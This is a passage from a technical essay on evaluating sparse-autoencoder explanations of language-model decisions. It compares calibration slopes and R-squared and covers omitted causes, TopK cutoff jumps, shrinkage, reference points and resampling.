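Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in ordinary runs in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. In the OLMo models, this pattern was absent early in training and developed later, so it does not follow from the architecture alone. The study measured whole outputs, so the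 cancellation could be stronger or weaker along the direction of a particular decision. Even so, it supports the view that a contribution at one layer may not last until the model decides.

The objection about compute is harder to dismiss. One run per prompt gives the contribution of every feature at a layer, but removing features one at a time takes a new run for each. With 100 active features per prompt and 1,000 prompts, that is 100,000 more runs, and testing every pair of features would take almost 5 million. McGrath and colleagues removed each of 64 layers (32 attention layers and 32 multilayer perceptrons) on 1,209 prompts, using replacements from 15 other prompts. If each replacement took its own run, they needed more than a million runs.

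Gradients reduce the computation needed because one backward pass per prompt predicts the effects of all features. The predictions are accurate for small changes but become less reliable for large ones, as Erramilli's results for attribution patching also showed. A researcher can therefore use gradients to choose a few features, then remove them to confirm their effects.

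## Does scatter count against an explanation?

In most regressions, some scatter is unavoidable. A nurse who measures a patient's blood pressure twice gets two different readings, so even the best prediction misses at least one of them. Decision scores don't have this noise, because a model computes the same score every time it gets the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A complete explanation would therefore have no scatter, and any scatter in a reconstruction comes from what the explanation leaves out or gets wrong. This is the basic argument for counting scatter against an explanation, as R-squared does.

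A defender of the slope can accept this and still argue that scatter often doesn't matter. Suppose a researcher claims that a model answers questions about whales and dolphins mainly because of a feature for sea mammals. That claim is about many decisions as a group, so errors of half a logit on single questions, some too high and some too low, don't contradict it, just as a warm day in January doesn't contradict the claim that winters are cold.

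According to this reply, scatter comes from minor influences that the explanation leaves out. But these influences usually lower the slope as well as R-squared. The slope stays at 1 only if the explained parts overshoot in some cases and the error cancels the excess, which is harder to excuse than leaving out minor influences.

### Omitted causes and added noise

Suppose a decision score is the sum of two independent parts, each with mean zero. The features supply one part, which has variance 3. The other part, which has variance 1, is an omitted cause, a signal that the dictionary lacks. The actual scores then have variance 4. The reconstruction is the features' part, and its covariance with the actual scores is 3 because the omitted cause is unrelated to it. The slope is 3/4 and R-squared is 1 − 1/4, so both are 0.75.

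Suppose instead that each reconstruction is the actual score plus unrelated noise. The actual scores have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The covariance is 3 again, but the slope is now 3/3, or 1, and R-squared is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

| | Omitted cause | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of actual scores | 4 | 3 |
| Variance of reconstructions | 3 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 1 |
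| Calibration slope | 0.75 | 1 |
| Reverse slope | 1 | 0.75 |
| R-squared | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The errors are equally large in both columns. Of the two slopes, an omitted cause lowers only the calibration slope, and added noise lowers only the reverse slope. Both lower R-squared.

Splitting the omitted cause into many small ones doesn't change the effect on the slope. Ten independent influences with a variance of 0.1 each would lower it to 0.75, just as one with a variance of 1 would. This weakens the earlier suggestion that reconstruction B's errors might come from many small influences. If those influences were missing from the dictionary and unrelated to its features, B's slope would have been below 1.

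Added noise appears in the features but not in the model's score. Features, bias and error always add up to the actual score, so the error must contain the same noise with the opposite sign. For a single decision, the explanation then attributes to the features some logits that had no net effect on the score.

The excess doesn't have to be random. If the reconstruction omits the same cause but makes every feature's contribution a third too large, its slope rises from 0.75 to 1. Its R-squared falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because the larger contributions add error. Scaling up a reconstruction until its slope is 1 can therefore make it less accurate.

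Most reconstructions will have a mixture of both faults. Writing E for the error y − ŷ, a researcher can measure the mixture with

c = −Σ ŷE / Σ E²

This is 0 for the omitted cause and 1 for the added noise. Putting it into the earlier relation between the two measures gives

slope = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − uncentred R-squared)

With an uncentred R-squared of 0.75, the slope is 0.75 if c is 0, 0.875 if c is 0.5, and 1 if c is 1. A negative c means that the error tends to reinforce the reconstruction, so the slope is below R-squared. Reconstruction A, which halved every score, has a c of −1. B has a c of 1 because the squares of its errors (−1, 2, 2 and −1) sum to 10, and the products of those errors with the rebuilt scores sum to −10.

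### How features overshoot

TopK autoencoders, a common type, produce errors that cancel an excess because of how they select features. They keep the k strongest features for each input and set all others to zero. The public ones for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768. A feature just below the cutoff contributes nothing, even though it would contribute at nearly full strength just above it.

Suppose the cutoff is at a strength of 2. One feature pushes towards yes by 1 logit per unit of strength, and another pushes towards no by 0.5 logits per unit. On one prompt, the yes feature is just above the cutoff and the no feature is just below it. On a nearly identical prompt, the no feature is just above the cutoff and the yes feature is just below it. The pair's contribution drops from +2 to −1, although the actual score has hardly changed, so the error rises by about 3 logits.

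Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often setting one active feature to zero causes such swaps. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for Pythia models, it changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. At the median, the features that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and the change in reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

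Even a small intervention can have this effect. Li proves that when one feature replaces another, the resulting change is at least the cutoff times the distance between the two features' directions, minus a term that shrinks as the intervention gets smaller. In a pair of autoencoders with ordinary ReLU features, whose strengths fall to zero gradually, the ratio was 0.045 instead of 1.25 or more.

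Li also tested whether better predictions of the features lead to better predictions of the model's output. One method assumed that the same features stay active after an intervention, while another worked out which features would be active afterward. On ordinary text at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the second method predicted feature strengths with a median relative error of 0.121, compared with 0.739 for the first. Li then inserted the predicted strengths into the model on a subject-verb agreement task, but kept the error from before the intervention.

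With these strengths in place, the second method's predictions of the change in the logit difference were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the first method and 0.237 for predicting no change. The model now contained the features' excess without the change in error that normally cancels it. A reconstruction can therefore describe the active features more accurately and still give a worse account of the decision.

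These experiments measured changes after an intervention, and the test of the model's output covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders. Similar swaps should happen between similar prompts, but Li did not measure how much scatter they add over a varied set of prompts. JumpReLU, another widely used design, probably has the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a JumpReLU feature keeps its strength above a learned threshold and is zero below it, so its contribution also jumps at the threshold.

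### What shrinkage measurements reveal

In older autoencoders, an L1 penalty causes the opposite fault by shrinking the reconstruction, so the error points in the same direction as the reconstruction. In early 2024, reconstructions from autoencoders of this type for Pythia-70M averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations in every layer but the last. Fitting a separate multiplier for each feature restored much of the missing length but reduced the squared error by only about 6%, so most of the error came from something other than scale.

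Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their work on gated autoencoders, give the formula for the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = mean(|x̂|²) / mean(x̂ · x)

Here x is the original activation and x̂ the reconstructed one. Since x = x̂ + e, the reciprocal of γ, which is the reverse slope for whole activations, equals

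1/γ = 1 + mean(x̂ · e) / mean(|x̂|²)

So γ is below 1 if the error tends to reinforce the reconstruction, above 1 if the error tends to cancel it, and exactly 1 if the error does neither overall. The same formula applied to decision scores gives 1 for the omitted cause and 1.33 for the added noise.

The original version of the paper had an error in the derivation of this formula, which Sam Marks pointed out. The old formula gave 0.58 instead of 0.5 for a quantity reconstructed at half its size. The two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage, so the correction did not change the finding that gating removes shrinkage. In ordinary autoencoders, γ fell further below 1 as the penalty increased.

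The corrected formula also shows why the length of a reconstruction is a poor test for shrinkage. If γ is 1, then

mean(|x̂|²) = mean(|x|²) − mean(|x − x̂|²)

so an imperfect reconstruction has to be shorter than the original even without any shrinkage. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, were about 10% too short. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so an autoencoder with no shrinkage would produce roughly this result if its squared error were 19% of the squared length.

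Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether correcting the scale would be enough. They froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and trained only a scale and a shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the gated autoencoder's advantage.

Newer designs mostly avoid shrinkage. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists JumpReLU and BatchTopK, in which the number of active features can vary between inputs, as alternatives to gating. TopK autoencoders need no penalty on strength. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared a TopK autoencoder with an L1-penalized one on activations from a toy model. Bal kept the same features active and adjusted their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 autoencoder and fell by 0.05% in the TopK one.

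A γ near 1 means that the error, like that from an omitted cause, neither reinforces nor cancels the reconstruction overall. This is compatible with Li's results, because the missing contribution of a feature that narrowly misses the cutoff can reinforce the reconstruction in some cases, which can offset the cancelling in others. Even if the two effects balance over all directions, they may not balance along a particular decision's direction, so c has to come from the decision scores themselves.

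If c is close to 0 for the decision scores too, the slope is close to uncentred R-squared, and the disagreement about scatter matters little in practice. If c is close to 1, the slope can be near 1 even when the error is large.

### Error that follows the activation

A cause that the dictionary's reconstruction omits is still present in the model's activation, so the activation should predict part of the error. Engels and colleagues tested this with TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector, then tested it on another 97,000.

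The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They also rule out the possibility that the regression merely undoes shrinkage. If it did, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

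The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and larger autoencoders had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Large errors are therefore concentrated on particular kinds of input, and scatter in decision scores may be too.

The error that the linear regression cannot predict seems to be of a different kind. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were less interpretable. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part also stayed about the same size when dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was similar. The jumps at a cutoff could contribute to the unpredictable part, because they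 are not linear in the activation, but the study did not test this.

Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the model on the result. Each part improved the model's predictions of text roughly in proportion to its size, so an error that a simple method can't predict can still affect what the model does.

A reconstruction can also omit a cause even when the dictionary contains its direction. In Bal's toy model, 22 features had a close match in a well-trained dictionary, but two of the matching entries never became active when the feature was present. In a badly trained dictionary, this happened for 17 of the 22. Comparing directions alone would not reveal the problem, because some of these matches were almost perfect.

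An omitted cause can affect the slope differently on different prompts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that training limits how similar a dictionary feature can be to patterns that remain in the error. These limits still allow a signal to remain in the error if it varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive. On the training data, the error should therefore have little in common with the features.

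The limits may not hold for other data. In autoencoders trained on web text, the clearest violations came from code, where features that usually represent formatting or byte-level information responded to whitespace. An error unrelated to the features on ordinary text may therefore reinforce or cancel them on code, which would change the slope. The amount of error can also change. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data need more features and often have a larger reconstruction error.

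### Predicting the scatter on held-out cases

To test whether scatter undermines a general claim, a researcher can try to predict the scatter. They split the cases into two halves, keeping different wordings of the same question together. On the first half, they calculate the slope and each case's scatter, then fit a regression that predicts the scatter from simple facts about the prompt, such as its topic, format or length. The strength of a feature that the explanation leaves out is another useful predictor. They then use the first half's slope to calculate the scatter in the second half, and measure how much of it the regression predicts.

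If the regression predicts the scatter in the second half, the scatter is at least partly systematic, and the explanation has a fault that the researcher can describe. Suppose that S, the squared scatter divided by the squared actual scores, is 0.25 and that the regression predicts 60% of the squared scatter. Then 0.15 is systematic, and 0.10 remains unexplained. If the regression predicts nothing, the claim about decisions in general is safer, at least for these predictors.

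In the earlier example, where the slope was 1.5 for animals, 0.5 for cities and 1 for both together, the scatter was half the actual score for animals and minus half the actual score for cities. A regression with a separate slope for each topic would predict all of this scatter. If the pattern also held for new questions, the researcher would have to replace the claim that the explanation recovers the full preference with a different claim for each topic.

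Using the features themselves as predictors can be misleading. In the omitted-cause example, the scatter is

r = ŷ − 0.75y = 0.25 × features − 0.75 × omitted cause

The features predict a quarter of the variance in r even though the omitted cause is unrelated to them. This happens because scatter is defined by subtracting a multiple of the actual score, which includes the features. The test is therefore worth repeating with the plain error, y − ŷ. In this example, that error is the omitted cause itself, so the features predict none of it.

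The predictors also have to be simple, and the researcher should choose them before looking at the second half. Both the actual score and the reconstruction are fixed functions of the activation, so a sufficiently complex predictor, such as one that reruns the model and the autoencoder, could reproduce all the scatter. Any result is therefore relative to the set of predictors used.

Even a linear regression can be too flexible for a small set of prompts. Engels and colleagues had 150,000 activations to fit a regression with fewer than 5,000 inputs. With 500 prompts and 4,000 inputs, a regression could fit half the prompts perfectly and still fail on the other half. A regression that uses only a few facts about each prompt as inputs is a better test then.

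A stricter version leaves out an entire topic or format, for example by fitting the regression on prose and testing it on code. The size of the scatter is informative even if the regression fails. If the scatter is much larger on code than on prose, the researcher should limit the general claim to prose.

Unpredictable scatter still matters for single decisions. Suppose the slope is 1 and the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The reconstruction then favours a different answer from the model in about 2% of cases when the model's actual score is 2, and in 38% when it is 0.3.

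## Should zero or the average be the reference point?

The calibration slope measures each of the model's preference scores from zero, while R-squared measures it from the average score. If a model prefers yes by about 5 logits in every case, an explanation that reproduces only this constant preference has a slope near 1, but its R-squared is about zero. The choice of reference point hardly matters when the scores average about zero, but it can determine the result when most of them have the same sign.

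### What zero means

A decision score of zero means a tie, but zero has no such meaning on many other scales. UCLA's *What is regression through the origin* predicts students' writing scores from their reading scores, on tests with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The line with an intercept has a slope of 0.55. If both tests had exactly these averages and spreads, a line through the origin would have a slope of 0.98, mostly because 50 is so far from zero. Zero has no special meaning on these tests, so the line needs an intercept.

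Statisticians accept a line through the origin when theory implies that one quantity is zero whenever the other is. Eisenhauer (2003), in *Regression through the Origin*, gives the example of sugar cane, since a farm with no land has no harvest. But even then, the data may not support such a line. Eisenhauer cites Hocking's (1996) warning that data far from zero are no evidence that the relationship stays linear down to zero. For 96 measurements of birds' eggs, a line with an intercept predicted height from width better than a line without one, even though an egg with no width would have no height.

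Decision scores need a different argument for using zero, which is that the order of the two options is often arbitrary and a good measure shouldn't depend on it. No theory implies that the reconstruction is zero when the model scores both options equally, because the autoencoder's constant may still push it towards one answer.

### Swapping the two options

A researcher can subtract the logit of no from the logit of yes, or the other way round. The order can also vary between cases. Li, for example, always subtracts the incorrect verb form from the correct one, so "is" comes first in some sentences and "are" in others.

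The earlier example had actual scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 and reconstructions of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a researcher swaps the two options in the fourth case only. The model and the explanation stay the same, but the actual score changes from −1 to 1, and the contributions of the features, the bias and the error also change sign.

The slope stays the same because it uses only products and squares, and changing the sign of both numbers in a product leaves the product unchanged. The shares of 22/36, 8/36 and 6/36 stay the same for this reason too. R-squared changes because the average score rises from 2 to 2.5, so the squared distances from the average add up to 11 instead of 20.

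| Measure | Original order | Fourth case swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Slope through the origin | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Slope with an intercept | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Intercept | 0.60 | −0.27 |
| R-squared | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Uncentred R-squared | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Swapping the options in the second and third cases instead would give scores of 5, −3, −1 and −1, which average zero, and R-squared would be 0.94. In this example, R-squared can range from 0.82 to 0.94 depending only on the order of the options. Swapping the options in every case doesn't change R-squared, because the average changes sign along with the scores.

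The results of statistical tests for an intercept also depend on the order. Eisenhauer describes a method by Hahn (1977) that fits both lines and compares their standard errors, the typical distance of the points from each line. In the original order, the standard error is 0.32 with an intercept and 0.58 without, so the method favours the intercept. After the swap, it is 0.67 with an intercept and still 0.58 without, so the method favours the line through the origin.

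Evolutionary biologists have the same problem when they study whether two traits evolve together. They calculate differences between related species in traits such as body mass and home range, and the direction of subtraction is arbitrary. Garland, Harvey and Ives (1992), in *Procedures for the Analysis of Comparative Data Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts*, show that a regression on these differences must therefore go through the origin. Felsenstein, who proposed the method in 1985, gives the same reason. *Independent contrasts and PGLS regression estimators are equivalent* (2012) later proved that this slope equals the one from a regression on the species' original values, if that regression accounts for shared ancestry and the traits evolve by a random walk.

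Medical statisticians also leave out the intercept when they compare matched pairs of one patient with a disease and one without. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* describes this analysis as equivalent to a logistic regression on the differences within each pair. For each pair, it uses the formula 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is a weighted difference. The same formula turns a decision score into a probability.

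The comparison with biology is only partly valid for yes-or-no questions. In Felsenstein's method, the two species have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average. A language model, however, may have a general tendency to say yes, which the average of logit(yes) − logit(no) measures. If every case uses this order, the average has a clear meaning, and so does R-squared. But correct minus incorrect is an equally natural order and can give a different R-squared, so a reported R-squared is incomplete without the order of subtraction.

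An apparent intercept can also come from a curved relationship. Garland and colleagues recommend plotting differences so that all values on the horizontal axis are positive, but warn that the points may then seem to lie on a line with an intercept. They call such intercepts artifacts, although some are a sign that the relationship is not straight. An L1 penalty could produce this pattern in decision scores. In the earlier shrinkage example, the penalty lowered strengths of 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 3.5. If these were decision scores, the line through the two points would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, which looks like a constant bias towards no. But if the autoencoder shrinks features for no in the same way, scores of −1 and −4 become −0.5 and −3.5, which is an error towards yes. The explanation would then recover half of a weak preference and most of a strong one, whichever answer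 the model prefers.

### When most scores have the same sign

Measuring from zero can give a high score to a reconstruction that misses every difference between cases. For example, if the actual scores are 4, 5, 5 and 6 and the reconstruction is 5 every time, the slope through the origin and uncentred R-squared are both 100/102, or 0.98. The slope with an intercept and ordinary R-squared are both zero, because the reconstruction is the same in every case. If the 5 logits come entirely from the bias, the bias has a share of 98%, but it can't explain why the model prefers yes more strongly in one case than in another.

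An identity shows how much of the slope comes from the averages. Let p be the number of cases times the squared average score, divided by Σ y². Then

slope through the origin = (1 − p) × slope with an intercept + p × (average reconstruction / average score)

This follows from splitting each score into the average score and its distance from that average, and splitting each reconstruction the same way. In the example with a constant reconstruction, p is 0.98, so the slope is almost entirely the ratio of the two averages. In the four original cases, p is 16/36 and the two averages are equal, so the slope is 20/36 × 0.70 + 16/36 × 1 = 0.83.

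Chemists have met this problem in models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure. They often check such models with slopes through the origin in both directions, which should lie between 0.85 and 1.15, and with a squared correlation, which should exceed 0.6. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models* includes a poor model that would look almost perfect from its slopes alone, which are 0.98 in both directions, but its squared correlation is only 0.26. This gap is possible only if the average activity is far from zero relative to the spread of activities.

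A defender of the slope can reply that the bias should count. If the model favors yes by about 5 logits in every case and a constant supplies those 5 logits, then the constant does account for most of each decision. This matters when explaining why the model said yes to a particular question, but not when explaining why it was surer about whales than about dolphins, because the constant cancels in the comparison. Bell and colleagues discuss the same choice for regressions. If the constant is one of the inputs, it receives part of the credit for the model's accuracy, which the researcher may not want. Subtracting the averages first removes that credit.

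The best remedy is often to choose more varied questions. Adding "Is a whale a fish?" to "Is a whale a mammal?" should produce a negative score as well as a positive one. If the scores add up to zero, a constant bias has a share of zero and the slopes with and without an intercept are equal. Swapping the order of the options doesn't help, because it reverses the bias along with the score and leaves the share unchanged.

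If the questions can't be balanced but the two options are the same in every case, it makes sense to report both slopes. In the original example, the slope through the origin, 0.83, includes the constant effect of the bias. The slope with an intercept, 0.70, excludes it and means that when the model's score is 1 logit higher, the reconstruction is only 0.70 logits higher on average. If each case has its own pair of options in no natural order, such as two people's names, the slope with an intercept depends on which option is arbitrarily counted as first, so only the slope through the origin is useful.

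### Why R-squared depends on how much the scores vary

R-squared falls when a researcher chooses cases with similar scores, because the same errors are then a larger fraction of the variation. In the original example, the errors are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and R-squared is 0.90. If the scores were 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 with the same errors, the average would still be 2, but the spread of the scores would be half as large. The unexplained fraction of the variation would rise from 0.10 to 0.40, so R-squared would fall to 0.60. The typical error would be 0.71 logits in both sets.

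When the average is the reference point, R-squared depends on the variance of the measurements, which makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Khodagholi and Yousefi tested their gene-silencing network on two sets of measurements held out of training. The mean squared error was 0.163 on the first set and 0.119 on the second, so the predictions were closer on the second. But R-squared fell from −0.005 to −0.324, because the variance of the measurements was 0.162 in the first set and only 0.090 in the second.

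*Analogue-based approaches in anti-cancer compound modelling* reports a similar pattern in chemistry. Most of its models for data with a broad range of activity had an R-squared of about 0.80, while some others were closer to 0.60. The models also differed in other ways, so the range may not explain the whole gap.

R-squared arguably should behave this way, because an error of 0.71 logits makes it harder to tell cases apart when their scores are close together. But a low R-squared on similar cases doesn't show that the explanation has become less accurate. Reporting the typical error in logits alongside R-squared lets readers see whether a low value comes from a larger error or a narrower range of scores.

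The average of the test scores is also an unusual baseline, because nobody knows it before seeing the scores. For the second set of measurements, Khodagholi and Yousefi calculated that always predicting the average of the training data gives an error of 0.159, compared with 0.090 for the average of the test data. Bell and colleagues use zero as the baseline, which requires no data and, for a decision score, amounts to predicting that the model is indifferent.

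Uncentred R-squared avoids this problem, but its values can't be compared with those of ordinary R-squared. Minitab's *Create models that go through the origin* states that R-squared measured from zero tends to be larger even if the fit is no better. In Eisenhauer's comparison of software, Excel and SPSS fitted the same line through the origin to the egg data. Excel gave an R-squared of 0.982, calculated from the average, and SPSS gave 0.996, calculated from zero. The line with an intercept had an R-squared of 0.984, so dropping the intercept seemed to worsen the fit in Excel and improve it in SPSS. Barrie (2018), in *Query on R-squared correlation coefficient for linear regression through origin*, found that the R programming language also switches formulas when the user removes the intercept.

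The R-squared that such software prints can also mislead because it measures how well the fitted line predicts the reconstructions, not how well the reconstructions match the actual scores. For a reconstruction that halves every score, a program that measures from zero would print an R-squared of 1, because all the points lie exactly on the line.

### Strong preferences and uncertain slopes

Measuring preferences from zero and squaring them gives most of the weight to a few strong ones. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) describes the same effect in training. If an autoencoder learns to reconstruct logits and one direction is scaled 100 times as much as another, an error in the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second.

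Survey statisticians have a formula that converts unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted cases. With the weights of the slope, it is

effective number of cases = (Σ y²)² / Σ y⁴

The effective number of cases for the scores 5, 3, 1 and −1 is 1.8. For a large set of scores normally distributed around zero, it is about a third of the actual number, so a slope from 300 prompts depends on about 100 effective cases. A few extreme scores can reduce the effective number much further.

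*Elevational Distribution and Extinction Risk in Birds* excludes points with very large residuals before fitting a line through the origin, because those points might influence the results too much. This is hard to justify for decision scores, since a strong preference is something the model actually computed and a large residual may be the most important failure of the explanation. It is better to keep every case and show how much the slope depends on the cases with the strongest preferences.

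Resampling is one way to calculate an interval for the slope. The researcher randomly draws a new set of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the slope. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. *Parasite resistance and the adaptive significance of sleep* uses resampling for regressions through the origin when the data have outliers or uneven variance.

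Each draw has to take a whole prompt, with its actual score and all its contributions. The contributions then still add up to the score, so the shares add up to 1 in every resample. Different wordings of the same question should also stay together, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

In the earlier example, where the slope was 0.92 even though four out of five answers were wrong, about a third of the resamples would leave out the one strong preference. Those resamples would have a slope of −1, and the 95% interval would run from −1 to 0.99. An interval that wide is a clear warning. But resampling can't reveal the problem if the original set contains no strong preferences of the kind the explanation gets wrong.

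A separate slope for each range of scores is more informative. A researcher might group the cases by preference, with groups for below 1 logit, between 1 and 3, and above 3. The overall slope is the average of the group slopes, weighted by each group's Σ y². In the original example, the scores of 1 and −1 have a slope of only 0.50, and the scores of 5 and 3 have a slope of 0.85. The overall slope of 0.83 is almost entirely due to the second group.

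The groups should depend on the actual scores, not the reconstructed ones. Reconstruction B rebuilt scores of 4, 2, −2 and −4 as 5, 0, −4 and −3. Grouping these cases by the size of the actual score gives a slope of 1 in both groups. Grouping them by the size of the reconstruction gives 1.4 for the larger ones and 0.6 for the smaller ones, because an error that enlarges a reconstruction also makes it more likely to fall in the larger group.

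Average errors also depend on whether weak effects are included. Li reports errors for all 9,600 interventions and separately for the 4,893 that changed the logit difference by at least 0.034. For one baseline, which let random features become active, the average error was 0.114 logits over all interventions and 0.185 over those with larger effects. The first average is lower partly because it includes interventions that had little effect to predict.

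The researcher should also test the explanation on different prompts from those used to choose its features. Suppose an explanation keeps the 100 features with the highest measured shares out of 1,000. Even if every true share is zero, some measured shares will be positive by chance. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, the top 100 will add about 0.18 to the slope on the prompts used to choose them and nothing, on average, on new ones. This problem doesn't arise if the reconstruction includes every feature.

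Chemists usually set aside part of their data before they build a model, a practice that *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules* describes as standard. No choice made in building the model can depend on the data set aside. Khodagholi and Yousefi got different results on the same 1,003 measurements when they excluded a major data source only from training than when they also excluded it from model selection. They also kept measurements from related gene sequences on the same side of the split, and a researcher should do the same with different wordings of a question.
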